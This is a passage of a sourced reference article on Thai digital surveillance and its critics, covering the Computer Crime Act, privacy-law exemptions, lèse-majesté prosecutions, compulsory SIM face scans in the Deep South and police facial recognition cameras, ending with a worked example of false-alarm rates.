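# Civil society criticism of digital surveillance and AI governance in Thailand

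## The critics, the privacy law and the Computer Crime Act

Thai rights groups have criticized the state's internet surveillance and its punishment of online speech since the late 2000s. The army seized power in 2006 and again in 2014, and the second junta governed until 2019. In 2020 and 2021, large, mostly young crowds called for reform of the monarchy, which Thai law protects with long prison terms. Officials gained new ways to watch and prosecute people online under both military and elected governments, and critics say the law sets too few limits on these powers. They criticize the Computer Crime Act of 2007, compulsory face scans for mobile phone customers in the Deep South (a mainly Malay Muslim region with a separatist insurgency), facial recognition cameras and phone spyware, and the state's guidelines and draft laws on artificial intelligence. Freedom House's *Thailand*, a country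 report on internet freedom that runs to the spring of 2024, gave the country 9 points out of 40 for the rights of users.

Thai Netizen Network, a recurring critic founded in 2008, campaigns for internet freedom and privacy by petitioning, explaining bills to the public and doing research with foreign partners. The British charity Privacy International worked with the network to write *State of Surveillance* (2016), a survey of Thai surveillance law and practice. It is unclear how active the network remained in 2025 and 2026, and the recent counts of prosecutions come from other groups.

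iLaw, short for Internet Law Reform Dialogue, started in 2009. The constitution then in force let 10,000 voters put a bill before parliament, and iLaw's founders wanted a place to draft such bills and collect the signatures. It still runs petitions, but it also keeps a database of free expression cases and follows parliament closely. Its staff go to court as well. In June 2023, Freedom House reported, iLaw's Yingcheep Atchanont and the human rights lawyer Arnon Nampa sued nine government agencies for 2.5 million baht over the alleged use of Pegasus spyware.

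iLaw is certainly active now, and it has powerful enemies. As Thairath Online reported in *Journalists Complain of SLAPP Lawsuits as MPs and Senators Criticize PM* (2026), Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul threatened to sue Yingcheep, who had publicised alleged collusion between Anutin's Bhumjaithai Party and senators.

A third group, Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, is the main source for case numbers. Lawyers and activists set it up on 24 May 2014, two days after the coup, to help people the military had summoned or arrested. It both defends the accused and counts the cases, so it has first-hand knowledge but is not neutral.

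### The privacy law and its exemption

Thailand's general privacy law is the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), passed in 2019 and fully in force since June 2022. It requires anyone who collects personal data to have a legal ground, with consent as the default. Collecting biometric data, including face scans, normally requires explicit consent.

Face scans are used for either verification or identification. Verification checks a face against one claimed identity, as when a phone shop compares a customer with the photograph on an identity card. Identification compares a face with a database of many people to find out whose it is. Verification requires the person to present themselves and claim an identity, but identification can use an image from a street camera without the person knowing.

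The PDPA protects people least in the areas where the state has the most reason to watch them. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Proposes Significant Amendments to the Personal Data Protection Act* (2026) lists the duties that exempt a government agency from the act: national security (including fiscal security), public safety, anti-money laundering, forensic science and cybersecurity. An exempt agency must still keep the data secure, but it does not need consent, and people cannot use the act to see or delete the data it holds on them. An army or police unit that collects faces for security reasons can therefore argue that the country's main privacy law barely applies to it. The regulator offers limited reassurance, since the committee that implements the act consisted mainly of government officials when it began work in January 2022, according to Freedom House.

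A bill now before the House of Representatives would add the prevention and suppression of corruption and misconduct to the list. Tilleke & Gibbins name the National Anti-Corruption Commission as the body most directly affected. The bill comes from the People's Party, as the news site Prachatai reported in a Thai-language article on the consultation in July 2026. This is a little surprising, because the party is also sponsoring bills to protect people who criticise the powerful.

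Most of the bill concerns matters other than corruption. It would make consent one of seven equal grounds for processing data, on the model of European Union law. At present, consent is the rule and the other grounds are exceptions. The bill would also define "government agency" for the first time. Baker McKenzie's *Thailand New Draft Amendment to the PDPA* (2026) lists state enterprises, parliament, the courts and public universities among the bodies covered. The definition should make it harder for a public body to claim that the act's rules for agencies do not apply to it. For critics of surveillance, though, the anti-corruption clause probably matters less than the exemptions for national security and public safety, which the bill leaves in place.

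Parliament took comments from 16 July to 15 August 2026. There has been no public sign of a vote since.

Twelve days after the consultation closed, Senator Phisit Apiwatnapong accused iLaw at a press conference of breaking the PDPA by disclosing details of the investigation into collusion over the Senate, according to Thairath Online's *Senator Phisit Criticizes Ice Cream* (2026; the title includes the nickname of another person he accused). iLaw, which documents state conduct, must follow a privacy law from which the security agencies are largely exempt.

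### What the Computer Crime Act punishes

An assembly appointed after the 2006 coup passed the Computer Crime Act in 2007, and another appointed after the 2014 coup amended it heavily. Much of the act deals with hacking, interception and damage to computer systems, which few people object to. The dispute is over Section 14, which makes it a crime to put certain kinds of data into a computer system. Posting on Facebook counts. As amended, the section covers:

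- false or distorted data, entered dishonestly or by deception and likely to harm the public, with an exception for defamation under the Criminal Code (paragraph 1);
- false data likely to damage national security, public safety, the economy or public infrastructure, or to cause panic (paragraph 2);
- any data that amounts to a security or terrorism offence under the Criminal Code (paragraph 3);
- obscene data that the public can reach (paragraph 4);
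- passing on any of the above while knowing what it is (paragraph 5).

The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or three if false data under the first paragraph harms only a particular person. The third paragraph covers data that breaches the Criminal Code's provisions on the security of the kingdom, whether or not the data is false. Those provisions include lèse-majesté, the offence of insulting the monarchy under Section 112, so almost any online insult to the king is also a computer crime.

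Under Section 15, a service provider that cooperates in, consents to or acquiesces in a Section 14 offence on a system it controls faces the same penalty as the person who posted the content. Privacy International noted that "service provider" could mean anything from a satellite link operator to a café with Wi-Fi. The 2017 amendment exempts providers from punishment if they follow the ministry's procedure for removing content.

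Since December 2022, a ministry rule has required providers to take down some kinds of content within 24 hours of a complaint, even if no judge has examined it. Companies risk prosecution for leaving up unlawful posts but lose very little by removing lawful ones, so the cautious course is to delete. It is hard to know how much lawful material has been removed this way, because deletions by private companies leave no court record.

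Blocking a whole website is a separate power under Section 20 and does require a court order. The ministry can apply for one when material breaks the act, threatens security or, since the amendment, offends public order or good morals without being illegal. In that last case, a nine-member screening committee must agree first. According to Freedom House, the digital ministry reported blocking 45,024 web addresses between October 2022 and December 2023, of which only 4,592 belonged to gambling sites. It reported more than 16,000 blocked websites in April 2024, up from 625 in March. The government has never published the number of addresses blocked by court order, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these blocks were political.

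In a plainly political case, the ministry blocked no112.org, which hosted a petition to repeal the lèse-majesté law, in February 2022. It cited the Computer Crime Act and the Gambling Act. Courts upheld the block in March 2023 and again in March 2024.

### How investigators find the author

Police need a name to charge someone over an anonymous post, and the Computer Crime Act requires internet companies to keep records that can provide it. Section 26 requires providers to store traffic data for at least 90 days. This data shows which address connected to what and when, but not the content of the message. Providers must also keep enough information to identify each customer for up to 90 days after the contract ends. The 2007 wording that Privacy International quoted allowed an official to extend the storage of traffic data to one year in special cases, and the amendment raised this to two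 years.

Section 18 lets officials obtain the data that Section 26 requires companies to keep. Without a court's permission, they can summon people for questioning, demand traffic data and order a provider to hand over customer records. These powers are enough to identify the person behind an anonymous account and find their address. Officials need a court's permission for more drastic steps, which are copying data, inspecting a computer system, seizing equipment, and decoding encrypted data or instructing someone to help decode it. In 2007, officials could use Section 18 only where they had reasonable cause to suspect an offence under the act. The amendment extended it to offences under other laws that involve computer data.

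In an early case, a court sentenced Thantawut Thaweewarodomkul in March 2011 to 13 years in prison over comments posted on a website he had designed for supporters of the Red Shirts, a mass protest movement of the time. Ten years were for lèse-majesté and three were under the Computer Crime Act. According to *Internet providers are helping the Thai government track down dissidents*, a 2020 New Mandala article, the internet company Triple T Broadband had revealed an IP address that connected him to the site.

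The same article also reports a much larger allegation from Wanchalerm Satsaksit, an exile whom unknown men abducted in Phnom Penh in June 2020. He had told the article's author that True, the country's largest internet provider, exposed hundreds of dissidents' account details to the junta after the 2014 coup. New Mandala acknowledged that this is difficult to corroborate, and it should not carry much weight. The law clearly requires providers to keep records and hand them over, but the state publishes little about how often officials use this power against critics.

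### From a Facebook post to a charge

Tiwagorn Withiton's case is a recent example of the lèse-majesté law, Section 112 of the Criminal Code, being used together with the Computer Crime Act. He became known for wearing a shirt with the words "I lost faith in the monarchy", and in May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a six-year lèse-majesté sentence over it. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights reported that he learned in prison that September of a further case under both laws, over five Facebook posts from July 2022. The complainant was Sonthiya Sawasdee.

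Anyone can file a lèse-majesté complaint. *Universal Periodic Review (UPR)* (2026), a submission to the United Nations by the Paris-based human rights federation FIDH, Thai Lawyers for Human Rights and Freedom Bridge, attributes 82 of 135 lèse-majesté cases between March 2022 and March 2026 to private complainants. Complainants can also choose where to file, because Thai procedure allows a case wherever somebody read the post. One Bangkok resident faced complaints in both Yala and Chiang Mai, about 1,800 kilometres apart.

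Once the police accept that a post may insult the monarchy, they add a charge under the third paragraph of Section 14 of the Computer Crime Act with little further argument. This charge often adds little to the sentence, because courts generally apply the heavier penalty when a single act breaks two laws, and lèse-majesté carries three to fifteen years on each count. Sentences become long when courts count each post separately. In December 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a 46-year term for Mongkhon Thirakot, with two years for each of 23 Facebook posts, some of which shared clips from foreign television. Shorter terms are more common. In September 2025, according to FIDH's *Thailand* (2025), a court sentenced the opposition MP Chonthicha Jangrew to two years and eight months under both laws for one post criticising royal and military spending.

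Even a simple text can lead to prosecution, and police have sometimes charged people over text they did not write. In April 2025 they charged the American academic Paul Chambers over a notice for an online seminar about the king's authority over military appointments. An institute in Singapore had published the notice, and, as FIDH stressed, Chambers did not write it. According to Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, his charge under the Computer Crime Act was based on the first paragraph of Section 14, which covers false data. Prosecutors declined to indict him a few weeks later.

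### The campaign against the amendment

Thai Netizen Network's largest campaign was against the bill that produced the current text of the Computer Crime Act. In 2016 it objected that the offences remained vague, that the bill would let the state block content that broke no law, and that providers would censor their users to protect themselves. An online petition against the bill drew more than 300,000 signatures, which the network and Amnesty International delivered to the legislature in December 2016. The signers' identities were not checked, but the number was very large for a country under military rule. The junta's appointed assembly passed the bill on 16 December by 168 votes to none, with five abstentions.

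The drafters' most useful concession to critics was the defamation exception in the first paragraph of Section 14, since companies and politicians had routinely added a charge under the Act to ordinary libel complaints. The drafters also reserved three of the nine seats on the screening committee for people from outside government with a background in human rights, the media or information technology. Those members are still a minority, however, and the committee still screens material that no law forbids.

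The defamation exception seems to have worked only in part. Thammanat Prompao, then an interim deputy prime minister, claimed in January 2026 to have filed at least 600 criminal defamation complaints over online criticism of him. FIDH found that people in such cases often faced charges in his home province of Phayao for libel, for violating the Computer Crime Act, or for both. A complainant who says a post is false, not just insulting, can still try to use the first paragraph.

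Officials have defended the law and the surveillance around it fairly consistently. Prayut Chan-o-cha, the junta leader and prime minister, said in 2016 that the amendment would help trace people who post things poisonous to society, and he denied that it violated anyone's rights. Privacy International quotes earlier police statements that were less careful. After the government bought a system to intercept calls and messages in 2011, a deputy head of the police technology crime division promised that officers would use it only with a court's permission. By 2013 the division's commander, Pisit Pao-in, was defending a plan to monitor the messaging app Line by saying that the checking took place overseas and so violated nobody's rights.

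The official case is partly reasonable, since every country needs to trace online fraud and threats, and that takes records of who connected to what. That need does not justify using the same powers against a petition about the lèse-majesté law. Thailand has shown little interest in narrowing these powers. At its last United Nations rights review, it declined all four recommendations to amend or repeal the Computer Crime Act or to stop using it against free expression.

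### How many people, and what could change

The April 2026 submission by FIDH and its partners gives the best recent figure for the act itself, at least 104 people charged in 110 cases between March 2022 and March 2026. Over the same four years, 103 of the 186 lèse-majesté cases they documented, or 55 per cent, included a charge under the act. If both figures cover the same set of cases, all but about seven of the 110 were also lèse-majesté cases. The total would then leave out nearly all ordinary libel complaints, like those Thammanat says he files by the hundred, and the true number of people charged under the act would be much higher.

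This is a change from a few years earlier. In 2020, New Mandala described officials increasingly using computer charges in place of lèse-majesté. After the protests began, officials returned to lèse-majesté in late 2020 and used computer charges alongside it.

A larger count by Thai Lawyers for Human Rights covers everyone prosecuted over political assembly or expression under any law, including pandemic emergency rules. It includes at least 2,004 people in 1,353 cases from 18 July 2020 to 31 October 2026, many of whom never faced a computer charge. The group had put the total at 1,346 cases at the end of February 2026, so only seven were added in the next eight months. The courts are still working through older cases, and some sentences are severe. In February 2026, a former member of the Progressive Movement, Pruetthigon Saragul, received 30 years for ten posts, according to CIVICUS Monitor.

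The Act on Promoting a Peaceful Society, an amnesty that took effect on 24 August 2026, has helped some defendants. It covers politically motivated acts between 2005 and 16 July 2025, and an earlier version of the bill listed the Computer Crime Act among the laws covered. But the amnesty excludes lèse-majesté, as Thai Lawyers for Human Rights have complained. The typical Computer Crime Act defendant, who has one charge under that act and one of lèse-majesté, would therefore still face the lèse-majesté charge, which is the heavier of the two.

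The other possible relief is a law against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which are brought more to silence a critic than to win. Three proposals were under consideration by October 2026, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Thailand* (2026). The Ministry of Justice draft covers civil and criminal cases, so as described it would apply to Computer Crime Act charges. It would let police, prosecutors and judges end a case early when the defendant was exercising constitutional rights in the public interest. The draft still needed the ministry's own approval before going to the cabinet.

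The People's Party stopped waiting and submitted four bills of its own. One would amend the Computer Crime Act directly. Its sponsor, Anusorn Kaewwichian, told Thairath Online in July 2026 that all four had completed public hearings and were waiting only for the speaker to set a date.

Either approach would fill a gap in the existing screening rule. Section 161/1 of the Criminal Procedure Code lets a judge dismiss a bad-faith case only if a private complainant filed it directly with the court. It does not cover complaints that go through the police and public prosecutors, the usual route for lèse-majesté, and the International Commission of Jurists and its partners had rarely seen anyone stop such a case. Neither proposal clearly settles whether a prosecutor would ever accept that a post about the king was made in the public interest. The answer determines whether an anti-SLAPP law would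 reach most of the computer cases that rights groups have counted or only the libel complaints. The International Commission of Jurists also wants the Computer Crime Act itself reformed, because it believes such lawsuits will continue as long as the laws behind them stay the same.

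## Compulsory face scans for SIM cards in the Deep South

The Computer Crime Act already requires phone and internet companies to keep enough information to identify their customers. In the Deep South, the army also wanted a photograph of each customer's face.

The Deep South consists of Pattani, Yala, Narathiwat and four districts of Songkhla, near the Malaysian border. Most people there are Malay-speaking Muslims, in a mainly Buddhist country that annexed the region about a century ago. A separatist insurgency flared up in early 2004 and has since killed more than 7,000 people, mostly civilians. The government responded with martial law in 2004 and emergency rule in 2005, which lets the security forces hold suspects for 30 days without a warrant. Human Rights Watch wrote in its *Submission to the Universal Periodic Review of Thailand* (2026) that impunity for security force abuses in the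 region "continues unabated".

### From a national rule to a regional order

The telecoms regulator, the National Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission (NBTC), first tried compulsory scans in the region in 2017. According to Perala (2017), new customers in the three provinces and two districts of Songkhla had to submit face and fingerprint scans from 1 June, and existing customers had 120 days to do the same or lose their service.

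In November 2017 the regulator announced nationwide biometric checks for people buying SIM cards, starting on 15 December. DW's *Thailand introduces biometric checks for SIM cards* (2017) reports that shops would match a buyer's fingerprints against the data on their national identity card, or scan the buyer's face if they had the equipment. People who already had a SIM card were exempt. Takorn Tantasith, an official at the regulator, said the main purpose was safer mobile banking and that the checks were "not aimed at tracking users".

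In June 2019, people in the Deep South learned that SIM cards bought before December 2017 were no longer exempt from face scans there. Prachatai explained that these cards would keep working without a scan elsewhere in Thailand. In the Deep South, customers had to take their identity card to a branch of their phone company, where they took one picture of the card and one of their own face. Thais call this form of face verification *song chae*, or two-shot registration. Visitors to the region also had to register.

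The deadline was 31 October 2019, but the Internal Security Operations Command (ISOC), the military-led body that runs counterinsurgency in the region, extended it to 30 April 2020. ISOC counted 1.5 million phone numbers in the area and excluded 300,000 on monthly contracts, leaving 1.2 million to register. Its legal division told a House committee that 7,305 officers had helped to register 888,813 of them by early December 2019. In July 2020 the total was still just under 900,000, so few numbers had been added since December.

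That left about 300,000 numbers unregistered, a quarter of those the army wanted registered. The phone companies began cutting people off, and the Cross Cultural Foundation, a Bangkok human rights group, received complaints from 12 May 2020. There is no official figure for how many lines were cut. The foundation's director, Pornpen Khongkachonkiet, estimated that about a third of nearly a million SIM cards had lost service or were at risk of losing it. Her estimate is close to the army's count of unregistered numbers, but ISOC maintained that many of these were idle or in use elsewhere.

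### Who gave the order

At first it was unclear who was responsible. Angkhana Neelapaijit, then a member of the National Human Rights Commission, was among those who received a text message in ISOC's name telling her to register again with a picture. In The Nation's *Facial recognition push in South raises rights concern*, ISOC's regional spokesman, Colonel Pramote Prom-in, denied sending such messages, saying, "We don't know their numbers." He said ISOC had only helped to publicise the deadline. That same week, *Thailand orders phone users in Muslim-majority south to submit photos* (2019), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, described the phone companies as acting on the army's orders.

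The Internal Security Operations Command (ISOC) was more open a year later, when the prime minister's office forwarded it a complaint from the Cross Cultural Foundation. In ISOC's *Response to a complaint about hassle among mobile phone users* (2020), its secretary general confirmed that the regional command had issued its own notifications on SIM registration. He cited a regulation under the 2005 emergency decree, which requires people to report or seek permission for devices that could be used in an insurgency, and another under the Internal Security Act of 2008, which lets officials restrict the use of electronic equipment to prevent grave danger. He also relied on the NBTC's notices about registering customers.

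So the army set the requirement and the deadlines, the regulator supplied its own notices and the registration app, and the companies disconnected people. Pramote's denial may have been literally true if the companies sent the messages in ISOC's name.

The legal basis for compulsory face scans looks thin. ISOC's summaries of the two security regulations mention neither faces nor photographs. ISOC said that the NBTC's notices required a face check, but BenarNews' *Thai Officials Order Cellphone Owners in Deep South to Have Photos Taken* found nothing about photographs in the notices published on 9 April and 21 June 2019. Tawee Sodsong, secretary-general of the Prachachat Party, which had won most of the region's seats, argued that without an act of parliament the measure might violate the constitution's guarantees of liberty and free communication. The Cross Cultural Foundation sued the NBTC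 on behalf of a Pattani resident. The case was still pending in late 2021, and its outcome is unclear.

### The people who lost their phones

The cut-offs came during the first months of the pandemic. Wannawawee Waeyoh, a 30-year-old teacher in Yala, used to call his elderly mother almost every day on a phone he had bought her, until the line went dead. He had not registered its SIM card, and he had to ask his sister to check on her. *In Thailand's Muslim south, phones cut off in surveillance crackdown*, Chandran's report for the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, Context, also cited rights groups who said many of those affected were old or lived in villages and could not get to a city in time.

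Others refused to be scanned. Coda Story interviewed Arief, 21, from Songkhla, who lost his mobile service because he would not give his fingerprints and a face scan to a government he did not trust.

Prachatai relayed a report that some customers had to photograph themselves as many as 20 times before the registration system accepted the picture, but it did not say how common this was. Student journalists wrote in Nisit Recorder's *Southern Thailand* (2020) that people who had confirmed their identity with a card, which the regulator allowed, were warned to do so again with a face scan.

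The available accounts are a very small sample. Chandran described one family's experience in detail, Coda Story interviewed one man who objected on principle, and the Cross Cultural Foundation reported "many complaints" without giving a number. Nobody appears to have surveyed the people who were cut off. The foundation's joint statement of May 2020, *If 'No One Left Behind' applies, the denial of mobile services must…*, warned about missed online lessons, lost income from online sales and an inability to make emergency calls. These are reasonable concerns for people without phone service during a lockdown, but the statement did not describe individual cases.

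Some residents approved. While having her picture taken in Yala, Thanom Petchmanee told The Nation that the requirement was a good step for safety. Korreeyor Manuchae, a lawyer in Yala, was less sure: "We don't oppose the move. But we are worried about it."

In reply to a complaint about disconnected users, ISOC wrote that it had received no complaints from users after the April deadline. People who distrust the army are perhaps more likely to call a rights group than the army, so the lack of direct complaints proves little. The nearly 900,000 registrations do not show that people liked the scheme either, since they stood to lose their phone service if they refused.

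### What the critics objected to

Thirteen organisations and seven academics signed the May 2020 statement. Most of the organisations were local groups, and neither Thai Netizen Network nor iLaw was among them.

Their main complaint was unequal treatment. The Cross Cultural Foundation argued that cutting off hundreds of thousands of people in a mainly Malay Muslim region could breach Thailand's constitution and the UN convention against racial discrimination. Anchana Heemmina, founder of the local rights organisation Duay Jai Group, called it "ethnic profiling of Malay Muslims". *Armed Conflict & the Human Rights Situation in the Southern Border Provinces* (2021), which the rights organisation Manushya Foundation submitted to the United Nations with three groups from the region, discusses the SIM rule alongside checkpoints and cameras that treat Malay Muslims as suspected insurgents. Pramote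 replied that soldiers and civilians had to follow the same rule. That is true within the region, but people elsewhere in Thailand with old SIM cards did not have to do anything.

The foundation also objected that customers had not agreed to a face scan when they bought their SIM cards, and that the companies might be breaking their contracts. Pramote saw no problem with consent, saying, "One can give up his or her cellphone because of fear of verification." For a family that depended on a prepaid phone during a lockdown, giving it up was hardly a free choice. The PDPA was not yet fully in force, and it exempts national security work anyway.

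It is also unclear who holds the photographs. In June 2019 Pramote said that they would go into a centralised database, but gave no details. Staff at DTAC, one of the phone companies, told Pornpen that it kept the pictures without adding them to a database of faces. In July 2020 ISOC said the claim that its regional command would store the registration data was "totally unfounded". In late 2021 the commander of the police operation centre for the southern border provinces told Chandran that biometrics had made it "more effective" to track suspects. These accounts could all be true if the regulator or the companies keep the pictures and hand them over on request, but none of the officials gave that explanation. A collection this large, with a name attached to each face, would also be useful for face identification. In BenarNews' *Thai Military Denies Using AI to Monitor Muslims in Deep South*,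 Colonel Watcharakorn Onngon, a deputy spokesman for the regional command, denied that anyone had linked the pictures to cameras, saying there was "too much room for error".

Pornpen in particular worried about wrongful arrest. In The Nation, she asked what the police might charge people with if their SIM cards turned up at a crime scene. In her experience, police who arrested a suspected insurgent over one gun could easily add ten more charges, often without grounds. A registration record shows who signed up for a number, but the phone may since have been lent, sold or stolen. The army argued that a face check makes it harder for insurgents to register a SIM card in an innocent person's name, which is a fair reply to part of this concern. The critics did not cite any arrest that the scheme had caused.

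### DNA samples and a useless bomb detector

Critics also judged the scheme by the security forces' past conduct. Since 2012, soldiers and police have taken DNA from Malay Muslims at checkpoints and during raids on homes and schools. Thai law allows DNA collection from criminal suspects, but many of these people were not suspected of anything. Bamrungchok's *A glimpse at Thailand's digital ID through the biometric profiling* cites at least 139 reports of forced collection that the Cross Cultural Foundation received between January and September 2019. Some people signed a consent form only after an officer had taken the sample.

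In April 2019, the army took DNA samples from at least 20,250 men called up for conscription in the region. Prime Minister Prayut said this was voluntary, but Chanatip Tatiyakaroonwong, a researcher who interviewed people in the region, found that most did not know they could refuse. The army took no samples from conscripts in 2020, which Nisit Recorder attributed to local protests. This is one of the few clear cases in which objections to biometric collection in the Deep South had an effect.

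In a letter dated 11 May 2015, four years before the face scans began, the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination asked Thailand about DNA samples taken from Malay students. The government acknowledged the letter in a later report to the committee and said that it had responded. New Mandala's *The Patani Panopticon* quotes the committee's concern that forced collection "could amount to ethnic profiling". For critics of the SIM scheme, the letter showed that the committee had already warned the government about collecting biometric data from this minority.

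In the same article, an activist from Songkhla, under the pseudonym Abdullah, said he would never register because the scans reminded him of the GT200. Security forces used this handheld device, which supposedly detected explosives, in the region from 2007 to 2010. In 2007 they relied on it to search houses and arrest more than 400 young Malay Muslim men, whom they sent to what New Mandala calls re-education camps. In March 2008, soldiers detained an imam, Yapa Kaseng, during an operation that used the device, and interrogators tortured and killed him. The science ministry tested the GT200 in 2010 and found that it succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, but victims received no reparations.

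Face verification works, though not perfectly, so comparing it to the GT200 is unfair as a criticism of the technology. The comparison is more persuasive about the institutions, because the security forces acted on the GT200's readings for years before the ministry tested it, and people in the Deep South suffered for the mistakes.

The UN committee addressed the region again in its *Concluding observations on the combined fourth to eighth reports of Thailand* (2022), which recommended that Thailand end mass and discriminatory DNA collection, discriminatory facial recognition and SIM registration for surveillance, and asked for legal safeguards with independent oversight. Angkhana had asked ISOC and the phone companies to explain who could see the data, but the National Human Rights Commission does not seem to have issued a formal finding. The UN committee noted that an international accreditation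 body had downgraded the commission, and expressed concern about how Thailand selects commissioners.

### Whether the attacks fell

The army argued that insurgents had set off bombs with mobile phones, using SIM cards from abroad or registered to other people, and that verifying owners would give investigators someone to trace. Prayut defended the scheme in June 2019 by saying that people in the south were not complaining because "they know it truly helps reduce violence". The first deadline was still four months away, so the scheme had had little time to reduce violence.

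ISOC wrote in July 2020 that the use of SIM cards in attacks had fallen markedly, and the police commander told Chandran much the same in 2021, but neither gave figures. Even a real fall would be hard to attribute to face scans, because violence was under pressure from other causes. Manushya Foundation noted that deaths and injuries had been declining since 2014. The main rebel group, the Barisan Revolusi Nasional, also announced a temporary ceasefire on 3 April 2020, and the pandemic restricted movement. A better test would compare the number of bombs triggered by phones with the number set off by clocks or radios, before and after the deadline, but the authorities do not appear to have published such a comparison.

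The army's favourite example also gives face scans less support than it appears to. In December 2018, bombs exploded by the mermaid statue on Samila Beach in Songkhla. According to Thai PBS World, Pramote said investigators had traced the SIM card to a teacher who allegedly bought ten of them online from Malaysia for her husband. They did this without a face scan. The beach also lies outside the area the order covered, so the order would not have blocked an unregistered card there.

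### Face scans for everyone

Romadon Panjor of Deep South Watch, a group that collects data on the conflict, warned in 2019 that the region had become a laboratory and measures tested there would spread nationwide. This happened with new SIM cards in August 2025, when the NBTC required live face checks across the country for every new card and for existing customers who replace a card but keep their number. Biometric Update's *Thailand mandates biometric liveness detection for SIM registration* describes how a customer must blink or hold still so that the software can rule out a photograph, video or mask. The stated reason for the rule is fraud, with no mention of the insurgency.

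Criminals soon found a way around the check. In February 2026, police raided suspects in a scheme to activate more than 2,000 fraudulent numbers. Sales agents had offered students SIM cards in return for face scans, then used the scans to activate the numbers. According to Thairath's *PDPC Orders Mobile Operators to Urgently Explain After Face-Scan Scam* (2026), the privacy regulator demanded an explanation from the phone companies. The live check could not catch the fraud because the faces were real. The scheme also makes Pornpen's question about SIM cards at crime scenes harder to dismiss, since a number can be linked to the verified face of someone who has never used it.

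Later in 2026 the NBTC told existing customers across the country to verify their identity or lose service on 31 August. Six days before the deadline, Post Today, a Thai business news site, reported that customers were confused and could not find out how to check their status, while the companies insisted that everyone had to verify without waiting for a text message. It is unclear how many had to scan their faces or how many lost service.

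Romadon was right about where policy was heading, although the scheme in the Deep South may not have led to the national rules. The regulator had announced nationwide checks for new cards in 2017, and the rise in online scams is enough to explain the stricter rules of 2025. People buying a SIM card in Bangkok and Pattani now face much the same scan, but the army set the rules under security laws only in the Deep South. ISOC does not seem to have withdrawn its order there.

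## Facial recognition cameras and spyware

On 20 January 2020, while ISOC was still registering SIM cards, Deputy Prime Minister Prawit Wongsuwan visited a camera control centre in Pattani and announced that the government would add AI to at least 8,200 surveillance cameras in the southern border provinces. This could go further than two-shot registration, which was only a form of verification. New Mandala could not establish whether the cameras would use the SIM card photographs, and the army has denied that they do.

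It is also unclear how many of those cameras received the software. Two and a half years later, *GeckoSpy* (2022), a spyware report by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, still described the system as planned. The police say much more about their cameras in tourist towns, where arrests bring good publicity.

### Police cameras in tourist areas

The Tourist Police, a national force, have used face identification software since July 2024. According to Pattaya Mail's *Tourist Police use AI surveillance to nab 180 foreign fugitives*, the software compares faces on busy streets with arrest warrants and watchlists in real time, using a database that the Central Investigation Bureau maintains. It alerts officers when it finds a likely match.

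In May 2025 the force's commander, Saksira Phueakum, credited the cameras with 180 arrests, including 102 in Pattaya and 54 in Chiang Mai, for offences ranging from theft to attempted murder. The Phuket News' *AI cameras net suspects in tourist hotspots* (2025), a reprinted Bangkok Post report, adds that the system also watches for about 600 people police have flagged for suspicious activity, including alleged pickpockets and illegal money changers. This list is harder to defend than the warrants, because courts issue warrants, whereas the police seem to decide for themselves who is suspicious and have not explained how anyone gets off the list.

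The cameras are also used to promote tourism. In September 2025 Thammanat Prompao, then a deputy prime minister, wanted to attract two million Chinese visitors in four months. The Nation's *Thailand Deploys AI to Hunt Criminals* (2025) described face scanning as a key part of the security campaign meant to reassure them.

The boldest claims about policing technology come from Pattaya, where the tourist police, immigration officers and the city run the system with help from Gorilla Technology, a UK-based company. In The Thaiger's *Big Brother hits the beach*, the regional police chief credited technology-driven policing with cutting assaults and property crime by at least 40 per cent. The article does not give the period or the number of crimes, and a police source quoted in it warned that "crime data can be soft" because many incidents go unreported. Even if crime did fall, extra patrols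 could have been the cause.

The individual arrests are easier to believe. The Pattaya News' *Pattaya Tourist Police Show Off Growing Use of AI Cameras and Drones* (2025) reports the arrest of three people wanted over "mule accounts", bank accounts that criminals use to move money. During a festival one April, a police vehicle with cameras, nicknamed "Predator Eyes on Mobile", identified an Indian visitor who had overstayed his visa by 43 days. Tomas's *Pattaya Police Use AI to Hunt Down Foreign Fugitives* (2026) reports another sweep by several agencies in October 2026. No police statement or national news report seems to confirm that sweep, although police have clearly used the technology in Pattaya for some time.

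Phuket has Tourist Police cameras too, along with a separate provincial network called Phuket Eye. The provincial police are expanding Phuket Eye from 233 to 503 cameras, with command centres at 11 police stations, at a cost of 98.7 million baht. A second phase would bring the total to 1,231. The provincial police commander said the network could recognise faces, read licence plates and analyse behaviour, and would store data for up to 30 days, according to The Phuket News' *Phuket steps up CCTV, sustainability and arts push* (2026). The police also intend to connect it to cameras owned by local governments and private companies.

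Accounts of the system conflict. The Phuket Express' *Phuket Enhances Security Measures Through Phuket Eyes System* (2026) describes facial analysis as an upgrade planned for the second phase, but that same month the police commander described it as an existing capability of the cameras. Officials expected the network to start in April 2026. In August, Tomas (2026) reported in *Phuket Advances "Phuket Eyes" AI for Crime & Traffic* that the police were making "huge strides" with it. The official briefings confirm that the project exists, but it is unclear whether the whole network is running or how many arrests it has led to.

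Thai authorities also use face identification outside the resorts. In January 2026, tourist police in the northeastern city of Khon Kaen arrested a man wanted on a drugs warrant after cameras there recognised him (Khaosod English, *Tourist police arrest fugitive in 440,000-meth-pill case*, 2026). In June, a government spokesperson said that an AI surveillance centre, the Intelligent Bird Eye Operation Center, would help officials detect "anomalies" in economic and tourist areas, but she did not explain what counts as an anomaly.

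Nearly everything known about these cameras comes from the people who run them. The police announce arrests but do not appear to have published how many faces the cameras scan, how often the software is wrong or how many alerts officers dismiss.

### False alarms and wrongful arrest

A hypothetical example shows why those figures matter. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted, and the software detects 90 per cent of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

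| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wanted people | 9 | 1 |
| 99,990 other people | about 100 | about 99,890 |

Only 9 of about 109 alerts, or one in twelve, would be right. The software rarely misidentifies any one person, but there are ten thousand times as many innocent people as wanted ones. If the false alarm rate were 0.001 per cent instead, there would be about one false alarm and nine correct alerts. Police can usually lower the rate by requiring a closer match, but they then miss more of the people they want.

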